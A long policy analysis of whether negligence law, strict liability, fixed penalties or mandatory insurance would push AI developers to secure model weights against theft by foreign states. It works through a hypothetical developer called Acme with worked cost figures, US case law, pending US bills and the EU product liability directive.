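The company should keep spending until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar. Suppose *L* is $400,000 and an attack would certainly succeed. In one version of the model, spending $100,000 halves the chance of success, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000. Any further dollar would save less than a dollar, so the company stops there, having spent 25% of the loss it originally expected.

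Gordon and Loeb tested two broad families of curves describing how spending reduces risk. In both, the best budget stayed below 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss and was often much lower. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the business school where both economists worked, still offers the figure to executives as a benchmark.

The benchmark's ceiling depends heavily on whose losses a company counts. Acme's expected loss of business is $0.2 billion a year, which gives a ceiling of about $74 million. Adding the damages it might pay raises the ceiling to about $180 million. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a later extension of the model that adds the losses that fall on others, which brings the expected loss to $10.2 billion and the ceiling to about $3.8 billion. An executive who followed the benchmark counting only Acme's own losses would reject the $1 billion defences, although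 they cost well below the ceiling for society.

The 37% result also assumes that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before it, that there are no large fixed costs, and that the company's spending does not affect the chance of an attack. Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians have since proved the result for many more curves relating spending to risk, and that other researchers have found cases in which it fails when the assumptions don't hold.

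Defence against a state may be one of those cases. RAND's experts thought eight attack methods were probably usable only by states. A developer that blocks four of these is still exposed to the other four, and a spy needs only one of them to get in. Some measures also cannot be adopted in part. A developer cannot build half of an isolated data centre, and a single forgotten connection means that a network is not isolated.

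Suppose Acme's first $0.5 billion would cut the chance of theft only from 10% to 9.8%, because a state would switch to the remaining routes. The second $0.5 billion would close those routes and cut the chance to 2%. The first half of the money would save society $0.2 billion a year, and the second half would save $7.8 billion. Anyone who approved each sum only if it paid for itself would reject the first $0.5 billion and never reach the second. A regulator who accepted the first half of the measures as a compromise would get one-fortieth of the benefit.

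The 37% ceiling can fail here as well. If the whole package cost $5 billion a year, that would be half of the $10 billion of harm other people could expect. It would still be worth buying, because it would save them $8 billion.

Liability has less effect on spending that comes in large units. Raising Acme's expected saving from $0.40 billion to $0.90 billion a year would more than double its incentive but might produce no extra security. A developer might also conclude that a determined state will break in whatever the developer does. In one of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves, the best extra spending on highly vulnerable information is zero because each affordable improvement achieves so little.

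### Losses no court would price

The calculations so far assume that victims could in principle claim the whole $100 billion. But courts compensate particular people for particular injuries, such as a hospital's repair bill or a patient's death, and some of the most serious consequences of a theft may not injure anyone in this sense. If a rival state used a stolen model to close a two-year gap in military technology, the country that lost its lead would be less secure, but no citizen could sue for that.

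A government that sued on its citizens' behalf would still have to put a value on the lost lead. That value depends on how long the lead would otherwise have lasted and on wars or negotiations that may never happen. Gordon and Loeb list the difficulty of estimating huge losses, particularly for national assets, as a limitation of their model.

Suppose that $70 billion of the harm from a theft of Acme's weights is of this kind. Victims could claim at most $30 billion, which Acme could afford, so it would no longer be judgment-proof. But its expected saving from the defences would fall from $0.40 billion to $0.30 billion, and it would buy them only if it expected to pay after at least 35% of thefts, up from 21%. A larger insurance policy would not help, because Acme would not legally owe the other $70 billion. A legislature could take a lost lead into account when setting a minimum level of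 security, without having to prove its value to a judge.

### When a rival is easier to rob

Acme's defences also do less good if a state can steal a similar model from somebody else. Economists call this interdependent security, and first analysed it for airlines. In 1988 a terrorist bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) recounts that the bag containing the bomb had been checked in at Malta with an airline whose security was minimal. It then passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection, because staff at each airport assumed that somebody had inspected it in Malta.

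*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives a numerical example with two identical airlines. Screening its own bags costs an airline 95. This reduces its expected loss by 100 if the other airline also screens, but by only 80 if the other does not, because a bomb may still arrive in a transferred bag. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to. If both screen, each bears a cost of 95. If neither does, each bears an expected loss of 280 and cannot improve its position by acting alone. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) find that in some versions of the problem, the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected companies grows.

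Something similar can happen inside one company. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* describes a firm with two divisions. An accident in either could bankrupt the whole firm, so carelessness in one lowers the return on the other's safety spending. A developer has the same problem if it keeps one copy of its weights in a well-guarded building and another with a weaker cloud provider.

One developer's weak security reduces the benefit of another's defences, because a thief can steal one model in place of another. Suppose a rival, Beta, has a model as capable as Acme's but weaker security. Whenever Acme's new defences stop a theft, the state turns to Beta and succeeds three times in four. The defences then prevent only a quarter of the harm they otherwise would, and society's gain falls from $8 billion a year to $2 billion. If the state succeeded at Beta nine times in ten, the gain would be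 $0.8 billion a year, less than the defences cost.

Acme's own incentive would shrink too. Acme might lose as much business from a leaked copy of Beta's model as from a leaked copy of its own. If so, the $0.16 billion it saved in lost business would fall to $0.04 billion at the three-in-four rate. Acme's expected damages would not fall for this reason, since it owes nothing for a theft from Beta. But they could fall because victims would find it harder to prove which model had harmed them if a state might have stolen either one.

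Kunreuther and Heal conclude that liability and insurance will not necessarily produce an efficient result, and that regulation, taxes or coordination through an industry association may be necessary. In their airline example, a rule requiring one airline to screen would be enough, because the other would then gain by screening voluntarily. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. It would not work on Acme at the figures used here, because even if Beta were perfectly secure, Acme would save only $0.40 billion a year by spending $1 billion. A promise from its rivals to spend would therefore not persuade Acme to do the same.

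## Writing a liability rule for harm done with stolen weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals Acme's weights and uses the model to shut down a regional power company. Patients die when hospitals lose power, equipment burns out, and thousands of shops lose a week's trade. Acme is the obvious defendant, because the victims have little chance of suing the thief successfully. US law gives foreign states immunity from most civil claims. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an appeals court dismissed a suit by an American who accused Ethiopia of infecting his home computer with spyware.

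The Trump administration favours lawsuits over new rules for AI developers. In October, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues existing liability laws would work better. The article also quotes a researcher at the Center for a New American Security who considers it unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

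Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wronged them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan says negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. He thinks negligence covers a failure to secure models against theft, and that product liability does not because it depends on a sale or commercial distribution. To win a negligence case, a victim would have to prove that Acme owed a duty of care and broke it, that the breach caused an injury, and that courts compensate injuries of that kind.

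### What counts as reasonable care against a state

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that US courts define the duty of care broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Courts hesitate to find a duty when the danger comes from someone else's crime, but they make an exception if the defendant actively increased that danger. Acme built the model and chose where to keep it, so it would struggle to argue that it owed no duty. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) includes negligent storage of a model among the things for which a developer may already owe damages.

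It is harder to say whether Acme broke that duty. Under a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The extra defences would have cost Acme $1 billion a year and prevented $8 billion of expected harm. Even if the court counted only the $30 billion per theft that victims might be able to claim, the defences would have prevented $2.4 billion a year, so Acme was careless by this formula. But a jury would not have such precise figures. It would hear experts disagree about whether the highest security levels are worthwhile, as RAND's experts did.

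The jury would also hear what other developers do. Courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, but following it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about on working radios. The court held the tug owners responsible even though most of the industry did not supply radios. Choi cautions that courts would not expect a developer to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice, a description that fits much of SL5.

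Choi suggests that AI developers might be better suited to the standard courts apply to doctors, who are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession. He has in mind a field where experts disagree about good practice. But the standard would work badly for defence against states. If every developer stopped at SL3, Acme could meet the standard by stopping there too, and the threat of a lawsuit would give no developer a reason to go further.

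If a legislature required a particular level of security, a court could treat a breach of the requirement as proof of carelessness, a doctrine called negligence per se. The doctrine applies only if the victim belongs to the group the statute was meant to protect and the harm is of the kind it was meant to prevent. Complying with the statute would help Acme but would not guarantee a win. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

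A statute's wording can affect who is liable after a theft, as two cases about car keys show. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in an alley with the key in the ignition, and a thief ran somebody over. A local law required drivers to lock unattended vehicles, and the court held the owner liable for breaking it. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the owner of a stolen car had broken a similar San Francisco ordinance, but California's highest court found no liability. That ordinance expressly provided that it had no bearing on civil suits. A security statute for model weights should therefore specify whether it protects people whom a thief later harms, and whether they can rely on it in court.

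Acme might argue that no reasonable precaution would have stopped a state's top-priority operation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly argues that negligence cannot cover harm from AI models that behave in ways nobody can predict or prevent, because no court can identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead with an activity can itself be careless if the risk left after precautions is too high. He cites a British judge who thought that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, nobody should play it there. A jury could likewise find that Acme should not have built, or kept online, a model it could not protect, though that would be a bold verdict against a company whose competitors all did the same.

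### The thief's crime as a superseding cause

Even if Acme was careless, it could argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause that ended Acme's responsibility. US courts generally reject this argument when the risk of that very crime is what made the conduct careless. Foreseeability therefore matters most, and developers have made it easy to prove by warning publicly that nation states want their models. But van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept", and courts sometimes declare a harm unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay.

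The two leading cases on stolen explosives reached opposite results. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site in Alaska and blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The state's highest court held the companies storing the explosives strictly liable. It reasoned that an explosion at the site was the danger that made storage hazardous, and that it was not extraordinary for thieves to destroy evidence. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), a thief took dynamite from a quarry company and used it three weeks later to bomb a house more than 100 miles away, killing a boy. Indiana's highest court held that the company was not liable.

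Stolen weights look more like the dynamite in *Bridges*, because the harm would happen far from Acme's data centre, perhaps years later, after the thief had chosen a target and planned an attack. A victim's lawyer would answer that dynamite is dangerous mainly where it is stored, whereas the whole danger of stolen weights comes from what a thief does with them elsewhere.

Suits over terrorist bombings also failed. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued companies that made ingredients of the bomb, including fertiliser. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a maker of ammonium nitrate. Appeals courts rejected the Port Authority's claim in 1999 and the Oklahoma City victims' claim in 1998. They emphasised that the bombers had turned a lawful product into a weapon by mixing it with other materials. A state that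 retrains a stolen model for hacking has also altered it, although a model that can already find and exploit software flaws needs much less alteration than fertiliser does to become a weapon.

Courts have been more willing to hold defendants responsible if their job was to keep attackers out. In 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed claims over the September 11 attacks to proceed against airlines, airport security companies and Boeing, which made the cockpit doors. He considered it foreseeable that hijackers would crash a plane and kill people on the ground. Nearly all those claims settled, so no jury decided whether the screening had been careless. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a jury did decide a claim that the Port Authority had failed to secure its underground car park. It assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority and 32% to the bombers. New York's highest court overturned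 the result in 2011, ruling that the Port Authority was immune as a government body.

Acme is more like an airport security company than a fertiliser maker, because it lost control of something it was supposed to guard. Data-breach suits support the comparison. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer had to take reasonable care of its staff's personal data, and that the hackers' crime did not excuse the employer.

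A state attacker does not automatically defeat such a claim either. The credit-reporting company Equifax lost records on about 147 million people in 2017 after failing to fix a known software flaw. In 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by consumers and regulators. Seven months later, the US charged four Chinese military officers with the theft. But Equifax's mistake was elementary, and the people who sued were those whose records it held. A hospital patient harmed by a stolen model may have had no dealings with Acme.

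A legislature could remove much of this uncertainty by specifying in one sentence that neither a theft nor a thief's later crime counts as a superseding cause.

### Would better security have prevented the theft?

A victim suing in negligence must show that Acme's carelessness caused the injury, usually by proving that proper care would more likely than not have prevented it. If the thief would have succeeded even against reasonable defences, Acme owes nothing.

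Acme's extra defences would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%, preventing eight thefts in ten, so a victim could pass the test. If the defences cut it only to 6%, they would prevent four thefts in ten. A victim relying on those figures would then lose every time, because any given theft would probably have happened anyway, and Acme would owe no damages for omitting the defences. Claims of this kind are hardest to win when the thief is one of the most capable states.

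Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. Ramakrishnan gives several examples. If a company failed to warn of a danger, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In one influential ruling, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain accident, and that accident happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. A jury could likewise conclude that Acme's missing safeguards caused the theft.

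Victims must also prove that the stolen model caused their injury. In litigation over DES, a drug given to pregnant women that later caused cancer in some of their daughters, victims often could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. California let them recover from the makers in proportion to each company's share of the market. Those victims knew that DES had harmed them, but victims of a cyberattack may not know whether any stolen model played a part. Stolen models also have no market shares that a court could use to divide liability.

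### Which losses count

The dead patients' families and the owners of the burnt-out equipment would have the best claims. The shops would probably recover nothing, because courts often refuse compensation for purely economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to the claimant or damage to their property. Choi notes that data-breach cases have become an exception. *Dittman* was one, but the employer in that case had collected the data from the people suing it.

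A theft that has not yet harmed anyone does not support a negligence claim. As Choi puts it, risky conduct alone "is not actionable, even if it is reprehensible." Federal courts apply a similar rule to data breaches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court refused damages to people who faced only a risk that false information in their credit files would reach a third party.

A victim who wins in court might still not collect full damages from Acme. In some states, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury blamed the foreign service for 70% of the harm, Acme would pay 30% and nobody would pay the rest. A liability statute can make the developer pay the thief's share too, on the grounds that guarding against the thief was the developer's responsibility.

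### Choices for the drafter

Under strict liability, victims would not have to argue about what care was reasonable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group on AI risk, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few companies. This would be especially hard for someone harmed with stolen weights, since Acme has good security reasons to keep its defences secret.

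Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets a court weigh the benefits of an activity as well as its risks. Under strict liability, a developer that had to pay for every misuse might withhold a model useful to millions of honest customers. This objection is weaker for theft, because customers gain nothing from poor security around the weights. Strict liability could still make a developer delay a valuable model until it could secure the weights, but a legislature may want that delay if the model is very dangerous.

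Negligence gives Acme slightly more reason than strict liability to buy the defences, but only if a court would accept nothing less as reasonable care. If the court would have accepted SL3, Acme owes no damages whether or not it buys the defences, so they save it only the $0.16 billion in lost business. Without a defined standard of care, this incentive therefore depends on juries, which may accept ordinary corporate security.

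Allowing governments to sue would help when many victims each lose a little, because a state attorney general could combine their claims. The federal government could also decide whether to reveal intelligence that private victims would never see. But a government that relies on a developer for military software may be reluctant to sue it, which is a reason to let private victims sue as well.

A cap on damages would make the developer's exposure more predictable. Congress imposed one within two weeks of the September 11 attacks, when it limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a public fund that eventually paid victims about $7 billion. But a low cap would destroy Acme's incentive to pay for the defences. With a cap of $10 billion per theft, the defences would save Acme only $0.96 billion a year, even if it paid the full amount after every theft.

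A presumption about causation would change Acme's calculation more than any other option. A statute could require courts to presume that the thief used the stolen model in an attack if the attack came within a few years of the theft and used abilities that the stolen model had and freely available models lacked. If this raised the chance of proof after detection from 20% to 80%, Acme would buy the defences if 30% of thefts were detected, but not if 20% were.

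The drawback of such a presumption is that Acme might have to pay for harm that its model did not do. Acme could rarely prove that its model was not responsible, because the evidence would be on a foreign government's computers. If several developers had lost similar models, the court would also need a rule for dividing the damages among them. And because the presumption would apply only to known thefts, developers would have another reason to want thefts to go undiscovered.

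Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, including in his forthcoming article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. If an AI system did modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add damages to reflect that larger risk. The developer would then pay for catastrophic risks in cases where it is still solvent and the courts still function.

For theft, the difficulty is a shortage of cases. Acme would leave about $97 billion of harm unpaid after each theft. If courts heard 20 smaller claims over the same weakness for every theft, they would have to add almost $5 billion to each, which Acme could pay. If they heard only two, they would have to add nearly $49 billion to each, almost everything Acme has. Nobody has publicly confirmed even one state theft from a frontier developer. An injured person would still have to sue over a near miss, and a legislature would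 have to loosen the usual limits on punitive damages.

### Ball's objections to governing AI through lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argues that tort law is a poor way to govern frontier AI. "Reasonable care" has no settled meaning for such a new technology, so developers would learn what it required only after years of litigation. Juries without technical knowledge would decide, and the answers could differ across 50 states. Ball also objects to holding the developer of a general-purpose tool liable for whatever its customers do with it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that private bodies certify developers and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

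Van der Merwe and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because a court can judge each case on current knowledge, whereas a regulator must rewrite its rules whenever the technology changes. They add that companies may find it harder to lobby many courts than one agency. Still, if forced to choose between lawsuits and regulation, they would probably choose regulation, partly because court judgments can take years or decades.

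Ball's point about misuse is weaker when the weights are stolen, because the thief is not a customer and Acme can improve its security without policing what millions of people type. His point about uncertainty is stronger, because a developer that needs years to build its defences cannot wait until 2035 for a jury to decide what it should have started building in 2027.

### What current US proposals would cover

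Members of Congress have put forward several liability proposals, which are at different stages. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, which would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

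New York's S8833 and Rhode Island's H8052 are state bills. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that any state could adopt.

| Text | Would it make a developer pay when a state deliberately misuses stolen weights? |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Probably not: it covers a product's design and warnings, not the storage of weights |
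| Trump America AI Act | Probably not, if courts read its similar product rules the same way |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Possibly, for hacking only |
| CLAIM Act | Possibly: it depends on whether a stolen copy still counts as the developer's agent |
| New York S8833 and Rhode Island H8052 | No: they reportedly apply only if no user intended the harm |
| ARCH Act | Probably, if the harm is catastrophic |

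The AI LEAD Act would help victims of a theft in some ways. Individuals, classes of victims and attorneys general could sue. Recoverable harm includes financial injury, so the shops might have a claim. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which would help when a theft stays secret for a long time.

But a claimant alleging a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative was available "at the time of sale or distribution". If Acme had never released the stolen model, there would be no sale to examine. The bill's definition of design also omits the security of stored weights, though it covers training, testing and fine-tuning.

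Under the bill, a "deployer" who intentionally misuses a model is liable as if it were the developer. Any person who uses a model counts as a deployer, and "person" includes a government entity, so the foreign service would fit the definition. Victims who cannot reach the developer can sue the deployer in its place, but no rule in the bill makes the developer liable in place of a deployer they cannot reach. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that it did not authorise or reasonably anticipate, and it might invoke this rule if a thief had removed the model's safeguards. Blackburn's draft also treats deployers who intentionally misuse a product as developers.

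According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) could hack. A court would have to decide whether "safeguards" means only training a model to refuse, or also guarding its weights. If it means only refusal training, a developer could comply fully even though someone who stole the weights could remove that training within hours.

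The draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A claimant would not have to prove a breach of duty, but the developer could still dispute causation. Speakers at a congressional panel in October thought liability might be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

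The ARCH Act comes closest to covering theft. It would make a developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", with no exception for theft or another person's crime. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack on the power company would qualify. But the bill leaves superseding cause to the courts, so Acme could argue that a thief, not the model, "caused" the harm. The bill also declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous but doesn't mention storage. A state that wanted to cover theft could add storage to that list and rule out the superseding-cause defence.

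### The EU directive and models that were never released

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's 1985 law on defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It imposes a form of strict liability, so a victim must prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and lets courts consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective.

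A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage. For example, if somebody exploits a flaw in a connected heating system and starts a fire, the manufacturer owes full compensation. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules go further than most US law on the issues that would be hardest for someone harmed with stolen weights.

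They may still not apply to stolen weights. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which does not include having it stolen. A developer whose unreleased model was stolen would therefore have a strong defence, although its newest unreleased model may be the one a state most wants to steal.

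The law is less clear if Acme already sold access to the model over the internet. A victim could argue that Acme had placed the model on the market and that weak protection of the weights made it defective. Acme would reply that it had supplied a hosted service with safeguards, and that the thief's copy was never its product. The directive's text does not resolve this point.

Even a successful claim would cover only part of the harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. The power company, the hospitals and the shops would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make AI negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

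### A fixed penalty for losing weights

A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by making developers pay a fixed fine whenever somebody steals their weights. The government would need to show only that the weights had been copied without permission, so no victim would have to prove an injury or trace it to the stolen model.

Suppose the penalty replaces damages altogether for Acme. The defences cost $1 billion a year and save $0.16 billion in lost business, so avoided penalties must cover the other $0.84 billion. The defences prevent an average of 0.08 thefts a year. The expected penalty per theft must therefore be $0.84 billion ÷ 0.08, or $10.5 billion, and the penalty itself must be $10.5 billion divided by the chance of detection.

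| Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Could Acme pay it from $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $210 billion | No |
| 20% | $52.5 billion | No |
| 30% | $35 billion | Yes |
| 50% | $21 billion | Yes |
| 90% | About $12 billion | Yes |

Removing the need to prove harm makes a large difference. The penalty works if the chance of detection is at least 21%, whatever victims could prove. If the chance is lower, the penalty would have to exceed everything Acme owns.

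If victims could also sue, the fine would reduce the money left to pay them. At 30% detection, a $31 billion fine would then be enough, but it would leave at most $19 billion for damages.

A US court might not allow such a fine. The Constitution prohibits excessive fines, and in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court found it grossly disproportionate to confiscate $357,144 from a traveller for failing to declare it. The Court has not decided whether the prohibition protects companies. If it does, a $35 billion penalty without proof of harm would clearly be open to challenge. The fine would be hardest to defend if Acme had fully met SL5 and a state had still broken in.

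The penalty also gives a developer a reason to monitor less. Suppose the penalty is $35 billion, Acme has not bought the defences, and better monitoring would raise the chance of detecting a theft from 30% to 90% without preventing any. Acme's expected penalties would rise from $1.05 billion to $3.15 billion a year. If Acme instead reduced its monitoring until the chance of detection fell to 5%, its expected penalties would drop to about $0.18 billion a year. The defences would then save it only $0.30 billion a year in penalties and lost business, so it would no longer buy them.

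Damages also discourage a company from investigating its own risks. Ramakrishnan warns that such an investigation produces evidence for the people who sue the company. If Acme hires a team to attack its systems and then doesn't fix a weakness the team reports, a victim's lawyer can use the report to argue for punitive damages. He doubts that strict liability would solve this problem, because proof of causation would become even more costly to the company that created it.

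The usual remedy is a lower penalty for developers that report their own losses, but a discount large enough to encourage reporting can leave the penalty too small to make them buy defences. Suppose outsiders would discover 10% of thefts without Acme's help, and Acme would lose all $50 billion it has if they discovered one it had concealed. By staying ignorant or silent, Acme would expect to pay $5 billion per theft. It will look and report only if the reduced penalty is no more than about $5 billion, less than half the $10.5 billion needed to make it buy the defences. A reduced penalty could achieve both aims only if outsiders would discover at least 21% of thefts themselves.

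The legislature can define a loss of weights so that developers benefit less from keeping poor records. The penalty could apply whenever an intruder reached the systems holding the weights and the developer could not show that the weights had stayed there. A developer would then gain nothing by deleting its logs after a known intrusion. This definition would not help with intrusions that nobody noticed, so the legislature would also have to require developers to keep and search logs, and let an inspector fine those that failed to, even if no theft had been discovered.

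## Requiring developers to carry insurance

A legislature could require Acme to carry liability insurance before it trains or runs a frontier model, much as nearly every US state requires car owners to carry it. The insurer would pay part of any damages Acme owed after a theft, so it would have a financial stake in Acme's security. But it would pay nothing if Acme weren't liable for the theft. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy draft, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability.

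### How an insurer can raise security

Insurers screen applicants before selling them a policy. An insurer could turn a developer away, or ask for evidence of how it stores its model weights. But cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking, rely mainly on questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. They also doubt that most insurers have the expertise to assess an AI company's systems.

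An insurer can also make cover conditional on precautions, and refuse to pay if the customer neglected them. For example, cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which makes staff confirm a login in a second way. Competition for clients weakens such conditions. Woods writes in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that applicants and their brokers used to seek out the insurers with the lowest standards and prices, which prevented better-informed insurers from applying what they knew.

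A third method is for insurers to charge companies less if they have better defences. To do that, an insurer has to know how much each precaution reduces claims. Cyber insurers have struggled to find out, because companies leave many incidents unreported and attackers change their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays the same as before.

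Insurers can audit a customer while the policy runs. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) reports hearing from people in the industry that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million (the limit is the most an insurer will pay). But an audit or investigation produces evidence for anyone who sues. After some breaches, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. Trout concedes that withholding findings can reduce liability while making harm more likely.

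Insurers can also pay for safety research. Trout, Dattani and Kvist note in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that US insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products and later set up an institute that rates cars' crash safety. An insurer gains less from such research if its competitors can use the results for free. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses.

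Insurance can also make Acme less careful. Suppose one policy covered the whole $100 billion of damages and its price depended only on Acme's revenue. The defences would then save Acme nothing in damages, whereas without insurance they would save it $0.24 billion a year. A $1 billion policy would have little effect on Acme's incentive to prevent such a theft, because Acme would still lose its own $50 billion. It would weaken the incentive more for a leak whose entire cost fell within the policy's limit.

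Correlated losses are a danger to the insurer. Insurers normally collect premiums from many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses together. Frontier developers are few, and several may use the same cloud provider or the same make of chip, so a government that found one flaw might steal from all of them in the same year. Cyber insurers have strictly limited how much cover they sell in response to similar risks.

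### What studies of cyber insurance found

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would spread good security practices faster than a regulator could.

Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, collected policies, security questionnaires and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Weber (2018), in *RAND draft report on cyber insurance sees more exclusions from IoT*, reported nearly 200 policies. The pricing rules varied widely, according to the summary in Schneier (2017), *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on the expected loss. Others adjusted that rate for the customer's industry and its revenue or assets. Only the more sophisticated insurers considered customers' answers about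 security. The filings show how insurers set prices, but not whether their customers suffered fewer breaches as a result.

Woods and Moore's *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* reviewed how insurers assess customers, prescribe precautions and help after an incident. It concluded that cyber insurance "appears to be a weak form of governance at present" (quoted in Schneier, *On Cybersecurity Insurance*). Insurers looked more at organisational procedures than at technical controls, rarely wrote basic security procedures into contracts, and offered discounts that gave customers only a marginal reason to invest in security. They did pay for outside experts after a breach, which suggests they had more faith in responding to incidents than in preventing them.

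These findings predate the surge in claims in 2019 and 2020 caused by ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers raised premiums sharply. Woods thinks the surge stopped insurers from competing to have the lowest standards and made room for those that can price risk accurately. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and largely agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication.

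Insurers and brokers have also begun to compare security measures with claims. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims and found that companies with securely configured systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. The insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that customers with one type of Cisco network device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Both companies sell or arrange insurance. Both results are also correlations, and a company that configures its systems well probably does many other things well too.

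None of this work measures protection against state attackers. Ransomware usually causes losses that the victim can claim on insurance, but spying usually does not. Trout notes that the SolarWinds intrusion was largely uninsured, despite its importance to national security. Claims records therefore contain little about the attackers that matter most here. Scanning is also better at finding unpatched servers than employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

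Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only regulation in advance is likely to substantially change how AI companies test and protect their systems. Trout replies that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations and so discourage reckless growth. But a developer that guarded its model weights well would pay no less under such premiums than an equally large one that left its weights exposed.

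### The discount on a $1 billion policy

Suppose Acme buys a policy with a $1 billion limit that covers thefts by states. Without the new defences, the yearly chance of a theft is 10%, and victims win damages after 6% of thefts. The insurer can expect to pay 10% × 6% × $1 billion, or $6 million a year. With the defences, the yearly chance falls to 2% and expected claims fall to $1.2 million. A premium that reflected the risk exactly would fall by $4.8 million, less than 0.5% of the $1 billion that the defences cost each year.

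| Policy limit | Expected claims without the defences | With the defences | Fair discount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| $2 billion | $12 million | $2.4 million | $9.6 million |
| $20 billion | $120 million | $24 million | $96 million |
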